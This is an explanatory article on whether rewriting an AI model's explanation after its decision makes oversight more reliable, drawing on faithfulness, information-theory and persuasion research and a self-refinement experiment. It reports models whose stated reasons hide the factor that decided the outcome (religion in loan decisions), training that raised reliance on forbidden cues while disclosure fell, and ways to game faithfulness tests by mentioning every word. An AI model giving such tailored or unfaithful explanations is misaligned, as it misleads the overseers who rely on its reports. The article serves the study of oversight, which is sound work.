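# Can rewriting an explanation after the decision make oversight more reliable?

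## What does it mean to rewrite an explanation after the decision?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a person or a machine produces after making it. Judges write opinions, doctors dictate notes, and a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) will generate reasons for an answer when asked. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, which means understanding the mechanism that produced the decision. Lipton observed that people offer only post-hoc explanations, and that how a person makes a choice may be quite separate from how they come up with the reasons they give for it.

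Post-hoc explanations are popular because they work on systems too complicated to read. They are just text, so somebody can revise them without changing the decision. Does the revised explanation help a supervisor better understand what produced the decision, or is it only a story that fits the decision better?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an application, and when an employee asks why, it gives low income as the reason. The employee, another model, or the same model given a second prompt then rewrites that explanation, but the application stays rejected. The new version might be clearer, add the applicant's existing debts, or replace low income with a missed payment.

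The decision here is the model's refusal of the loan, and the explanation is the text that gives a reason for it. The overseer is whoever uses that text to decide whether to accept, correct or investigate the refusal. This could be a compliance officer, a court, or a second model that monitors the first. Rewriting means changing the explanation without changing the decision. If the model rereads its reasons and then approves the loan, it has changed the decision rather than rewritten the explanation.

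*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the invented bank example. Seven language models acted as loan officers on synthetic applications, and the researchers varied one attribute at a time. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and it cited religion in neither. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, but an editor who had only the refusal or only the approval could improve the wording without getting any closer to identifying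 religion as a factor.

### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Write x for the input (the application), y for the answer and e for the explanation. The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to each answer once it has the input. In the order that researchers call predict-then-explain, the model works like this:

y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)

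It draws an answer from the application, and then an explanation from the application and the answer together. Explain-then-predict turns this round:

e ~ p(e | x), then y ~ p(y | x, e)

Both orders go back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain the judgement. Its version of explain-then-predict was stricter than the formula above. The network that chose the answer received only the explanation, not the original sentences, so whatever influenced the answer had to pass through the explanation. The paper notes that this works only if the explanation determines the answer, and it may not. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park", and equally well why the same sentence contradicts "there is no person in the park".

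Current language models mostly use the looser form, which Sun (2026) writes out for the chain of thought in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The answer can depend on that text, but the model still has the whole loan application as input, so the answer can also depend on details that the text leaves out. The loan texts that Arcuschin and colleagues collected were chains of thought, which is how a paragraph about debt ratios can precede a decision that depended on religion.

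Rewriting has a notation of its own. In the procedure of Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, a model first produces y from x, then a first explanation e⁰ from x and y. In each later round r it produces a new explanation eʳ from x, y, the previous explanation and some feedback f:

eʳ = M(x, y, eʳ⁻¹, f)

Each round of rewriting takes the model M's answer y as an input but doesn't output a new answer, so rewriting can't change y. This is also true if the text started as a chain of thought. If an employee edits that reasoning after the model has answered, the result is a post-hoc explanation, because the answer never depended on the edited words.

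### Accurate and convincing are different properties

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no cue to distrust it. Such an explanation is usually called a rationalization. People produce rationalizations, and models' first explanations are often unfaithful too.

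Readers' ratings cannot show whether an explanation matches the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that a reader who could tell whether it did would not need the explanation, so ratings measure only plausibility. Usefulness is also a poor guide. They described an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

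They also thought no explanation could meet a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. It makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, low income might correctly explain most of the bank's refusals but not this one.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguished two senses of "faithful". Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects the process that led to the decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. An explanation written after the answer can't meet that second requirement, but it can still be explanatorily faithful.

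An explanation written after the decision can still identify what changed the answer. In one example, researchers gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, a sentence about people riding a carriage behind four horses and asked how it bore on the claim that the horses were scrawny. The model answered "neutral". When they inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", the probability of "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%. The model then explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The reasoning is odd, but it correctly picks out the word that changed the answer. Explanations can also miss the cause, as in an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), where a man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building. Calling the building "greyish" moved a model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment" on the claim that the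 man was outdoors, but the model's explanation was about the sweeping, not the added word.

A rewrite comes after the decision it explains, so it can never be causally faithful to that decision and can at most describe it correctly. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, makes the related point that when the explanation comes second, nothing in the system's structure guarantees that it is faithful. The 2024 paper warns that even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning text, the text could misinform the overseer if the model uses words differently from human readers.

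### Reporting a cause and defending a decision

A compliance officer who reads the bank's explanation may be asking "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" or "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) cite this distinction in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. The bank answers the first question by reporting what caused the refusal, and the second by arguing that the refusal is right.

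Rewriting can strengthen an explanation as an argument but make it false as a report of what happened. The strength of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it or when. If an editor adds the bank's published debt limit and shows that the applicant exceeds it, the case for refusal is stronger and the officer has something to check. But the addition is false as a report if the limit played no part in the model's decision.

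Writers disagree about how closely explanation and justification are tied. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a definition in which a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone actually reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal practice, treats the explanation as part of the justification, which first gives the factors that led to the decision and then shows why the decision was right and just. A letter that argues well from factors the model never used is a good justification under the first definition but a defective one under the second. A bank can mislead the officer by offering a sound argument for the refusal and letting the officer take it for an account of how the decision was made.

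On the legal reading, an overseer can test a justification against other cases, because a legal reason typically invokes a rule broader than the case at hand. If the bank refuses this applicant because their income is below some threshold, it should refuse others below the threshold too, and the officer can check their files.

A true report also does not settle whether the decision was right. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that in science, a model that predicts well and a faithful explanation of what it computes are not enough to justify a claim about how the world is organised. Likewise, even if the bank's model predicts defaults well and income did drive the refusal, it does not follow that low income causes default, since low income might only accompany the cause.

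### What goes into a rewrite

The value of a rewrite to an overseer depends heavily on where its content came from. Three cases are worth keeping apart:

- **Rewording.** The language changes and the content stays. "Income insufficient for requested principal" becomes "You do not earn enough to borrow this much."
- **New content from the same material.** The model rereads the application, the refusal and its earlier text, and adds that the applicant also has two car loans. All of this was available the first time.
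- **New content from fresh evidence.** The bank reruns the application with a higher income and gets another refusal. It reruns it with a different post code and gets an approval. Then it changes the letter.

Different kinds of rewriting are easy to confuse, because an explanation rewritten using new evidence about the model can look identical to one rewritten without it. Wang and Atanasova's procedure includes both kinds. In one version, the feedback is a critique that the model writes after rereading the input, the answer and its own explanation, so it adds no new evidence. In another, the feedback is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The researchers computed some of these lists from the model's attention weights, or from gradients, which track how strongly the answer responds to each word. These lists are new evidence because they come from measurements of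 the model at work, though they are only as good as the measuring method. The researchers produced other lists by prompting the model to score the words itself. Those lists have the same form but are based only on the input and the answer.

Wang and Atanasova, however, tried self-critique because they thought only the model has access to its own internal reasoning. If that is right, a model that rereads its explanation might add something true that it left out the first time, and "the same material" would include more than an outsider can see on the page.

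### Why people disagree about allowing it

An explanation that can be revised may drift towards whatever satisfies its reader. Lipton warned that when developers optimise post-hoc explanations "to placate subjective demands", the result may be plausible but misleading, whether or not anyone intended it. He cited a precedent in human admissions decisions, which officials attributed to virtues like "leadership". Journalists and social scientists had found that these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the party giving an explanation may be motivated by a desire for trust, while the party receiving it wants to know about causes that are not obvious.

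Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found this kind of pressure in the training of language models. They put a cue in the prompt, such as the worked solution to a maths problem, and instructed the model not to use it. The reward model, a program that scores responses in place of a human judge, received only the text and scored correct answers lower when the response disclosed using the solution. In seven of eight comparisons, training on such scores increased the model's reliance on forbidden cues, while disclosure of that reliance rose more slowly or fell. Giving the reward model evidence of whether the cue had changed the answer reduced the problem. The scores covered the answer as well as the explanation, so the experiment did not strictly test rewriting. If anything, a rewrite seems more exposed to this pressure, because the answer is fixed and only the wording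 can be improved.

The drift can happen without a false statement. Most events have many causes, and people who explain them pick one or two, as Mittelstadt and colleagues stress. If income and post code both contributed to the refusal, an editor can delete the post code and every remaining sentence will still be true.

The opposite worry is that banning revision also prevents people from correcting mistakes. Suppose the bank's first explanation cited income, but its reruns show that the post code was decisive and income irrelevant. If the explanation can't be changed, the applicant takes a second job, applies again and is refused again, while the compliance officer investigates the wrong thing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that someone may have to explain a model retroactively in legal proceedings, but also reports the common complaint that post-hoc methods give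 false explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is also critical of these methods. It grants that they can succeed in principle, but objects that ordinary training aims at prediction and does nothing to ensure that they will.

Lipton set a condition that bears on both worries. To help someone contest a decision, an explanation must make claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. If the bank replaces "income" with "post code" in its explanation and lets the refusal stand, the applicant at least knows what to contest.

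## Can a rewrite contain anything the first explanation lacked?

Suppose the bank runs two models that refuse the same application, one because of the applicant's income and the other because of the postcode. Both give "income too low" as the explanation. An editor who receives the application, the refusal and the explanation sees identical documents in both cases, so even a careful rewrite can't show whether income or postcode caused the refusal.

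This is the idea behind the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the general version: applying a function to some data never increases the information that the data carry about something else. For the loan, write C for the true cause of the refusal and e′ for the rewritten explanation, and keep x, y and e for the application, the answer and the first explanation. Then

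I(C; e′) ≤ I(C; x, y, e)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In words, the rewrite can't carry more information about the cause than the application, the answer and the first explanation carry together. This holds whether the editor is a person or a language model, and even if the editor makes random choices, as long as the editor is connected to the cause only through those three items.

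### The limit in 100 refusals

Suppose that among 100 refusals, income decided 70 and the post code decided 30. The overseer knows these proportions but can't tell which refusals are which. The uncertainty about any one refusal is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

A writer who gives income as the reason every time is right in 70 cases, but the explanation gives the overseer 0 bits of information about the cause, because the text is the same whatever the cause was. An editor who makes it clearer, longer or more sympathetic doesn't add any information about the cause.

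Accuracy doesn't measure how informative a writer's explanations are. If a writer always named the wrong one of the two causes, an overseer who noticed the pattern could reverse every explanation and recover the full 0.88 bits.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the application as well as the first explanation, so a rewrite can be more informative than the first explanation. Suppose 20 of the 30 post-code refusals went to applicants whose income was plainly high enough, and none of the income refusals did. An editor who reads the applications and changes "income" to "post code" in those 20 cases supplies about 0.45 bits per refusal, where the first explanation supplied none. All of this information came from the applications, so an overseer who had read them as carefully would have learned nothing from the editor.

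### Getting past the limit

The most direct way to get past the limit is to collect fresh evidence. An editor reruns each of the 100 applications with a different post code and reports whether the refusal turns into an approval. It does if the post code decided the case, but not if income did. The report therefore always identifies the deciding factor, which supplies the full 0.88 bits per refusal. This is consistent with the theorem because the result of the rerun joins x, y and e on the right-hand side.

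The figure of 0.88 bits depends on the assumptions that the flips are free of noise and that each refusal had a single decisive cause. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and if the rerun pointed to the wrong cause one time in ten, it would supply only about 0.46 bits. If an applicant's income and post code were each enough for a refusal, changing the post code alone would not change the answer, and the editor would wrongly clear the post code.

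The limit also doesn't apply to a writer who still has access to the cause of the decision. A human loan officer may remember being put off by the address, even if the file contains no record of that reaction. A language model revising its own explanation may have similar access, as Wang and Atanasova supposed, because it still has the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour) that produced the refusal.

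Finally, the theorem doesn't account for how well the reader can use the information. A rewrite that adds no information to the file may still help someone who couldn't have understood the file without it.

### Readers with limited capacity

Someone with the application and a complete copy of the bank's model has, in the classical sense, all the information about the refusal. They could work out every step of the computation, so even rerunning the model would tell them nothing new. But no compliance officer can work out why a model refused a loan by reading billions of weights.

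Classical information theory does not account for this difficulty because it assumes that observers have unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces several apparent paradoxes to that assumption. One concerns AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, which both have short descriptions, so by classical measures it learned almost nothing.

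Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for limited observers. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use. The usable information that a text T gives this reader about the cause C is

I_V(T → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | T)

The first term is the lowest average surprise the reader can achieve when guessing the cause without the text, and the second is the lowest they can achieve with it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true cause, so a confident wrong guess produces high surprise. If V contains every possible method, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

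For a limited reader, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power a reader could decrypt it, so by the classical measure the encrypted version is as informative as the plain text. A human reader gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. If t is the decryption procedure, then

I_V(t(T) → C) > I_V(T → C) ≈ 0

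Some rewriting, like decryption, lets readers use information they already had but couldn't extract. Suppose the compliance officer receives a log of thousands of internal measurements, from which a specialist could work out that the post code was decisive. The officer gets roughly 0 bits from the log and up to 0.88 bits from one sentence stating the specialist's conclusion. Even plain rewording can help an applicant who doesn't know what "principal" means.

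The gain depends on the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what a reader can use beyond what they already have from another source. This version suits rewrites because the overseer usually already has the first explanation. The sentence about the post code adds nothing for the specialist who has studied the log.

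Processing doesn't always help a limited reader, however. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of on-off cells after 48 steps under each of three simple rules. The models quickly mastered one rule, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third. The rules were about equally simple and took the same amount of computation, but only the third produced much structure for the models to learn. Similarly, longer rewriting may produce text that is no easier to learn from.

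Processing also cannot help if the text contains no information about the cause. Xu and colleagues prove that a text statistically independent of the cause has zero usable information about it for every reader. The writer who always gives income as the reason therefore scores zero on this measure too.

Their measure is never negative, because they assume that a reader can ignore a useless text. A real overseer may believe it instead.

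### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A reader who can name the murderer in a detective novel before the reveal must have worked it out from the clues. The author didn't have to, because an author can choose the murderer first and then write clues that point to that character. Someone who rewrites the explanation for a refusal is in the author's position, because they already know the decision and have to write reasons that lead to it.

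When the stated reasons lead neatly to the refusal, that is evidence for the explanation only to the extent that true explanations fit more often than false ones. A competent editor will produce an explanation that fits well whether income or the post code decided the case, so the fit should hardly change the overseer's mind.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built an economic theory on the assumption that people don't reason this way. In their theory, a persuader and a receiver both know the same facts, h. The persuader can't change the facts but can propose an account of how they came about. (The paper calls these accounts "models".) The receiver already has a default account d, along with prior beliefs μ₀ about the state of the world ω, and adopts the persuader's account m if

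∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω) ≥ ∫ π_d(h | ω) dμ₀(ω)

where π_m(h | ω) is the probability that account m gives to the facts when the state is ω. Put simply, the receiver goes with whichever account makes the known facts most likely.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On the default account, which is also the true one, a single success rate θ applied to all five startups. The probability of the record is then

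∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

with the integral running from 0 to 1, and the investor's forecast for the sixth startup is 4/7, or 57%. Now a persuader argues that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups are relevant. The probability of the record becomes

∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%

and the forecast rises to 4/5, or 80%. The false account fits five times better than the true one, so the investor adopts it.

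That factor of five is inflated, because the persuader looked at the record before deciding where to put the change. The change could have come after the first, second, third or fourth startup. If the investor gave all four possibilities equal weight, the average probability of the record would be 3.8%, and the advantage over the true account would shrink from 5 to about 2.3. The investor should also consider how common such changes are. The receivers in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory make neither adjustment and judge the account as if the persuader had proposed it before seeing the record.

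An editor who explains a loan refusal has many more than four options, since a file may contain dozens of facts that could count against an applicant. Asking for a longer file doesn't necessarily help the overseer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that more data can make persuasion easier, because a longer record has more places where someone can claim that "this time is different", and the true account may fit it less well if the outcomes are largely random.

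Persuaders can't make people believe anything they like, though. In another of the paper's examples, an investor called Pat thinks that 20% of mutual funds are good, and that in a given year a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns and a bad fund a 25% chance. High returns therefore have a probability of 35% overall. When a fund has high returns, Pat's belief that it is good rises to 43%, but Pat won't invest below 50%. Suppose a broker claims that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do. That would make high returns only 20% likely, so the claim fits the fund's results worse than Pat's own view does, and Pat rejects it as too good to be true. The broker does better by admitting that bad funds have high returns 18.75% of the time. This account fits as well as Pat's, and in the theory people accept a persuader's account when it ties with their own. It raises Pat's belief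 to 57%, which is enough for Pat to invest.

The most persuasive explanation may be one that admits a few doubts, so an overseer shouldn't assume an explanation is more faithful just because it admits them.

Under the theory, persuasion can help. A patient who can't interpret test results learns nothing from them alone, so a doctor's account can be useful even if the doctor has an interest in one treatment. Persuasion does harm when it replaces an accurate view the receiver already held, or when the receiver rejects a better available account because it fits the evidence less well.

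### Do people really prefer the account that fits best?

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory on participants recruited online. Investors saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and they knew that its chief executive had changed once during that time. An adviser then sent three numbers: the year of the change, the company's success rate before it, and the success rate after it. The first two numbers served as an explanation for the third, and only the investor's estimate of the third affected anyone's pay. Some advisers earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if the investor was pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate.

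In the paper's example of how an adviser might cheat, the executive really changed after year 6, and the success rate was 66% before and 50% after. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic moves the change to year 3 and gives the rates as 33% and 72%. The adviser gives the low early rate only to make the high later rate fit the record. In the experiment, advisers who wanted investors to be optimistic gave, on average, a higher later rate and a lower earlier rate than those who wanted them to be pessimistic.

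It worked even when advisers had no more information than investors did, and investors knew this. In another version, investors chose between two narratives, one from a human adviser and one from a computer program. The researchers varied how well the program's supporting numbers fitted the record but kept its forecast the same. Better support made investors 7.8 percentage points more likely to choose the program's narrative. This modest effect came entirely from details that had no bearing on anyone's pay. In a round where the program gave the true process, investors still chose the human adviser's narrative 49% of the time.

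In a separate comparison, investors who received all three numbers ended up no closer to the adviser's forecast, on average, than investors who received the forecast alone. Explanations that fitted the record well drew investors towards the forecast, but those that fitted it badly were less persuasive.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors: disclosing the adviser's incentives, asking investors to form their own view first, and hiding the company's record from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor significantly closer to the truth. Disclosure did reduce the extra error caused by lies, from about 9.3 percentage points to 5.4. But around 30% of the narratives from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and disclosure may have made investors too suspicious of those.

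According to the theory, hiding the record from advisers should have made persuasion harder, because they can't tailor a story to a record they can't see. It didn't, so tailoring a story after the facts is probably only part of the reason investors went wrong.

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested the adoption rule without a persuader, so trust in an adviser couldn't affect the results. Participants guessed which of two bags, A or B, a coloured ball had come from. They saw two accounts of what the bags contained, one of which was true, and what each account implied about which bag it was. In about a third of answers, participants put full weight on the account that fitted the ball better. In another 12%, they put full weight on the worse-fitting account, mostly, it seems, by mistake. In 18% of answers, they ignored what the ball revealed about which account was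 true, and only 8% of answers matched the correct calculation.

Choosing the best-fitting account each time can make people more confident of the same conclusion whatever they observe. In an illustration from the paper, the two bags are equally likely at the start, each holds six balls, and the accounts give these numbers of purple balls (the rest are orange):

| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B |
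| --- | --- | --- |
| First account | 1 | 3 |
| Second account | 5 | 1 |

If the ball is purple, the second account fits better and gives bag A a probability of 83%. If the ball is orange, the first account fits better and gives bag A a probability of 63%. Either colour makes the person more confident in bag A. Somebody who weighed both accounts correctly would go up to 60% after a purple ball and down to 43% after an orange one. When Aina and Schneider compared participants' answers for the two colours, both answers moved in the same direction in half of the pairs.

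An overseer who gets a tailored explanation for every decision faces the same risk. One refusal may be attributed to income and the next to debt. If each explanation fits its own file, the overseer can grow more confident in the system with every case, regardless of what the system is doing.

Details that carry no information can also mislead people. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants true facts that had no bearing on which of two possibilities was correct. Participants should have kept their existing beliefs, but some revised them as though both possibilities were equally likely. This happened most often when the facts appeared as clues in a story, and almost never when the same story contained an explicit message that there was no information. If overseers react like this, an editor could weaken a well-founded suspicion by adding true but irrelevant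 details about the applicant.

### Claims the overseer can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. In the standard theory, receivers consider why someone would send a given message. Barron and Fries worked out that an investor who reasoned this way in their experiment would ignore the year of the change and the earlier success rate, because a dishonest adviser can tailor those numbers to the record. If the adviser had no extra information, the investor would ignore the whole message. The actual investors in the experiment did neither. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), a UC San Diego trial due to end in December 2026, is examining how narrative persuasion interacts with an adviser's informational advantage.

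*Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants were remarkably good at rejecting accounts that contradicted the data. This is a weak safeguard when explanations are rewritten, because an editor who can see the file will avoid contradicting it. The overseer can reject careless explanations, but several that fit the file will remain.

A claim about what the model would do in a different case is more useful than a claim about which factor mattered most, because the compliance officer can test it. For example, the officer can check "The model approves the same application with a different post code" by rerunning the model, and will find it false if the editor made it up. The officer can't test "Your income was the main factor" against anything in the file, so it adds little information.

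Even then, an editor can choose which results to report. Suppose the editor tries 20 irrelevant changes to the application, and each has a 5% chance of flipping the answer through noise alone. There is a 64% chance that at least one flips it, and the editor can then present that change as the cause. Testing the change a second time would expose many of these accidents. The officer can also ask for the results of all 20 reruns, or choose which changes to test.

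## Did explanations become more accurate when models revised them?

Wang and Atanasova had four language models answer questions, explain the answers, and then revise the explanations up to three times while the answers stayed fixed. With the best kind of feedback, the average share of explanations that failed a faithfulness test fell from 54.81% to 36.02%. This drop may not mean the explanations became more accurate, because a model can pass the test more often just by mentioning more words.

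### How the models revised their explanations

Wang and Atanasova's method, SR-NLE (self-critique and refinement for natural language explanations), uses one model for every step, without extra training. After choosing an answer, the model writes an explanation, ideally in two short sentences. In each round, it receives feedback and rewrites the explanation, with instructions to keep whatever was correct and stay close to the original length.

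When the feedback is self-criticism, the model is prompted to say whether its explanation reflects its actual reasoning, whether anything important is missing or wrong, and what to change. It may reply that the explanation needs no improvement. The model writes a new critique in every round.

When the feedback is a list of the five most important input words, the list stays the same in every round. The model must work these words into its explanation naturally rather than quote them as a list. If the explanation already includes them, the model should repeat it unchanged.

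To make a list by prompting, Wang and Atanasova asked the model to rank the input words by how much they had helped it choose. They made other lists from attention, the internal weighting that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word as it produces the next one. For the rest they used integrated gradients, a method that starts from a neutral input, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each word along the way. Models break words into pieces, so for attention and integrated gradients the score of a word w was

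score(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ|

where i runs over the pieces of the word, j runs over the pieces of the answer, and aᵢⱼ is the influence of one on the other.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a word that pushed the model away from its answer can score as highly as one that pushed it towards it. But the revision prompt describes all five words as having contributed significantly to the model's reasoning. A model could therefore present a fact that counted against its answer as a reason for that answer.

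### The test and the results

The models were versions of Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion weights. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. For e-SNLI, they judged how one sentence relates to another. For ComVE, they chose which of two sentences violates common sense. For ECQA, they answered common-sense questions with five possible answers.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and Atanasova used the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and other researchers had introduced in 2023. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, made 20 altered versions of each question by inserting an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. If the insertion changed a model's answer, the inserted word must have mattered. The explanation of the new answer then passes the test if it contains that word and fails if it doesn't. The unfaithfulness rate is

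explanations that omit the inserted word ÷ insertions that changed the answer

where both counts cover only the insertions that changed the answer. The first explanations had an average rate of 54.81% across the four models and three datasets. Revision brought it down as follows:

| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-criticism | 50.64% | 48.57% | 47.58% |
| Word list, by prompting | 39.01% | 37.47% | 37.23% |
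| Word list, by integrated gradients | 38.80% | 36.84% | 36.30% |
| Word list, by attention | 38.48% | 36.58% | 36.02% |

One round of revision with a word list achieved most of the improvement. Self-criticism helped much less. Wang and Atanasova also tried a method without revision, in which the model wrote 20 explanations and a program picked the one closest in meaning to the average. That brought the rate down to 49.74%, only about two percentage points worse than three rounds of self-criticism.

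Individual results varied a lot around the averages. With attention-based lists, Qwen's rate on e-SNLI fell from 42.90% to 19.10%, but Llama's on ComVE only fell from 72.91% to 60.37%. Falcon got slightly worse on e-SNLI when it criticised itself. Extra rounds could also undo some of the gains. On ECQA, Mistral improved from 47.03% to 40.60% after one round with a prompted word list, but its rate rose to 43.12% by the third.

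Surprisingly, the prompted lists worked almost as well as the ones that came from measurements inside the model. Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that models can identify what was important in their own reasoning. That may be right, but the inserted words are often conspicuous. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a large Qwen model switched from "neutral" to "contradiction" when "exultantly" was inserted into the claim that a teacher wants her class to enjoy a field trip. Most readers would probably put "exultantly" on a list of important words without knowing anything about Qwen. To test whether the lists depend on self-knowledge, researchers could have a different model, which never answered the question, write them. If its lists worked equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the first model had any special knowledge of itself.

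### A perfect score for repeating the question

The counterfactual test covers only insertions that changed the model's answer. In the SR-NLE experiment, 22,815 of 240,000 insertions (9.5%) did so across all models and datasets. A model could also mention the inserted word in all the other cases without worsening its score.

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues pointed out that a model can always pass this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since the question includes the inserted word. But an overseer who reads that explanation learns nothing about which words were important.

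The following year, Siegel and colleagues formalized the observation. They call a faithfulness measure α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though there is no statistical relationship between which words its explanations mention and which words affect its answers. They proved that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset, where 1 is a perfect score. Their proof uses a model that picks its answers at random and copies the input as its explanation. Some insertions will appear to change the answer by chance. The explanation always mentions the inserted word, so the model gets a perfect score, although the inserted words had no effect on its answers.

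Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but Llama 2 70B showed a similar pattern. When it answered first and explained afterwards, it failed the counterfactual test 24.1% of the time on ECQA and 29.3% on e-SNLI, so its ECQA explanations looked more faithful. Siegel and colleagues also measured the correlation between whether an explanation mentioned an inserted word and how large an effect that word had. It was 0.411 on e-SNLI and only 0.083 on ECQA. The ECQA explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered, perhaps because the explanations were wordy and repeated large parts of the question.

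### Counting the words that didn't matter

To help an overseer, an explanation has to mention what changed the answer and leave out what didn't. The true positive rate, T, is how often explanations mention inserted words that changed the answer, and the false positive rate, F, is how often they mention inserted words that didn't. The counterfactual test measures only T, since the unfaithfulness rate is 1 − T.

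The correlation from 2024 takes both kinds of word into account. For each inserted word, Siegel and colleagues computed the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the model moved between answers, from 0 to 1. Adding "joyous" to the sentence about the horses gave a distance of about 0.7. They then correlated that distance with whether the explanation mentioned the word.

Commercial models don't always reveal their probabilities, so in 2025 Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version called the phi-CCT, where CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test. It correlates whether the answer changed with whether the explanation mentioned the word. If k is the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't, then

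φ = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

Perfect explanations score 1. If explanations mention both kinds of word equally often, T − F and φ are both zero, so mentioning everything no longer improves the score. Across the models and prompts tested, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, compared with 9% for the counterfactual test.

An invented example shows how much can depend on F. Suppose researchers make 2,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer. A model's first explanations mention 45 of the 100 words that mattered, and its revised explanations mention 64. The unfaithfulness rate falls from 55% to 36%, much as it did with SR-NLE. The outcome for an overseer depends on what happened to the 1,900 words that didn't matter:

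| | Words that mattered, mentioned | Other words, mentioned | Unfaithfulness | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First explanations | 45 of 100 | 570 of 1,900 (30%) | 55% | 0.071 |
| Revision adds words of every kind | 64 of 100 | 931 of 1,900 (49%) | 36% | 0.065 |
| Revision adds only words that mattered | 64 of 100 | 570 of 1,900 (30%) | 36% | 0.159 |

The score on the counterfactual test improves by 19 points whether the revised explanations mention more words of every kind or add only words that changed the answer. If they mention more words of every kind, φ falls from 0.071 to 0.065, and an overseer who picks a mentioned word has a 6.4% chance of finding one that changed the answer, down from 7.3% before the revision. If they add only words that changed the answer, φ more than doubles and the overseer's chance rises to 10.1%.

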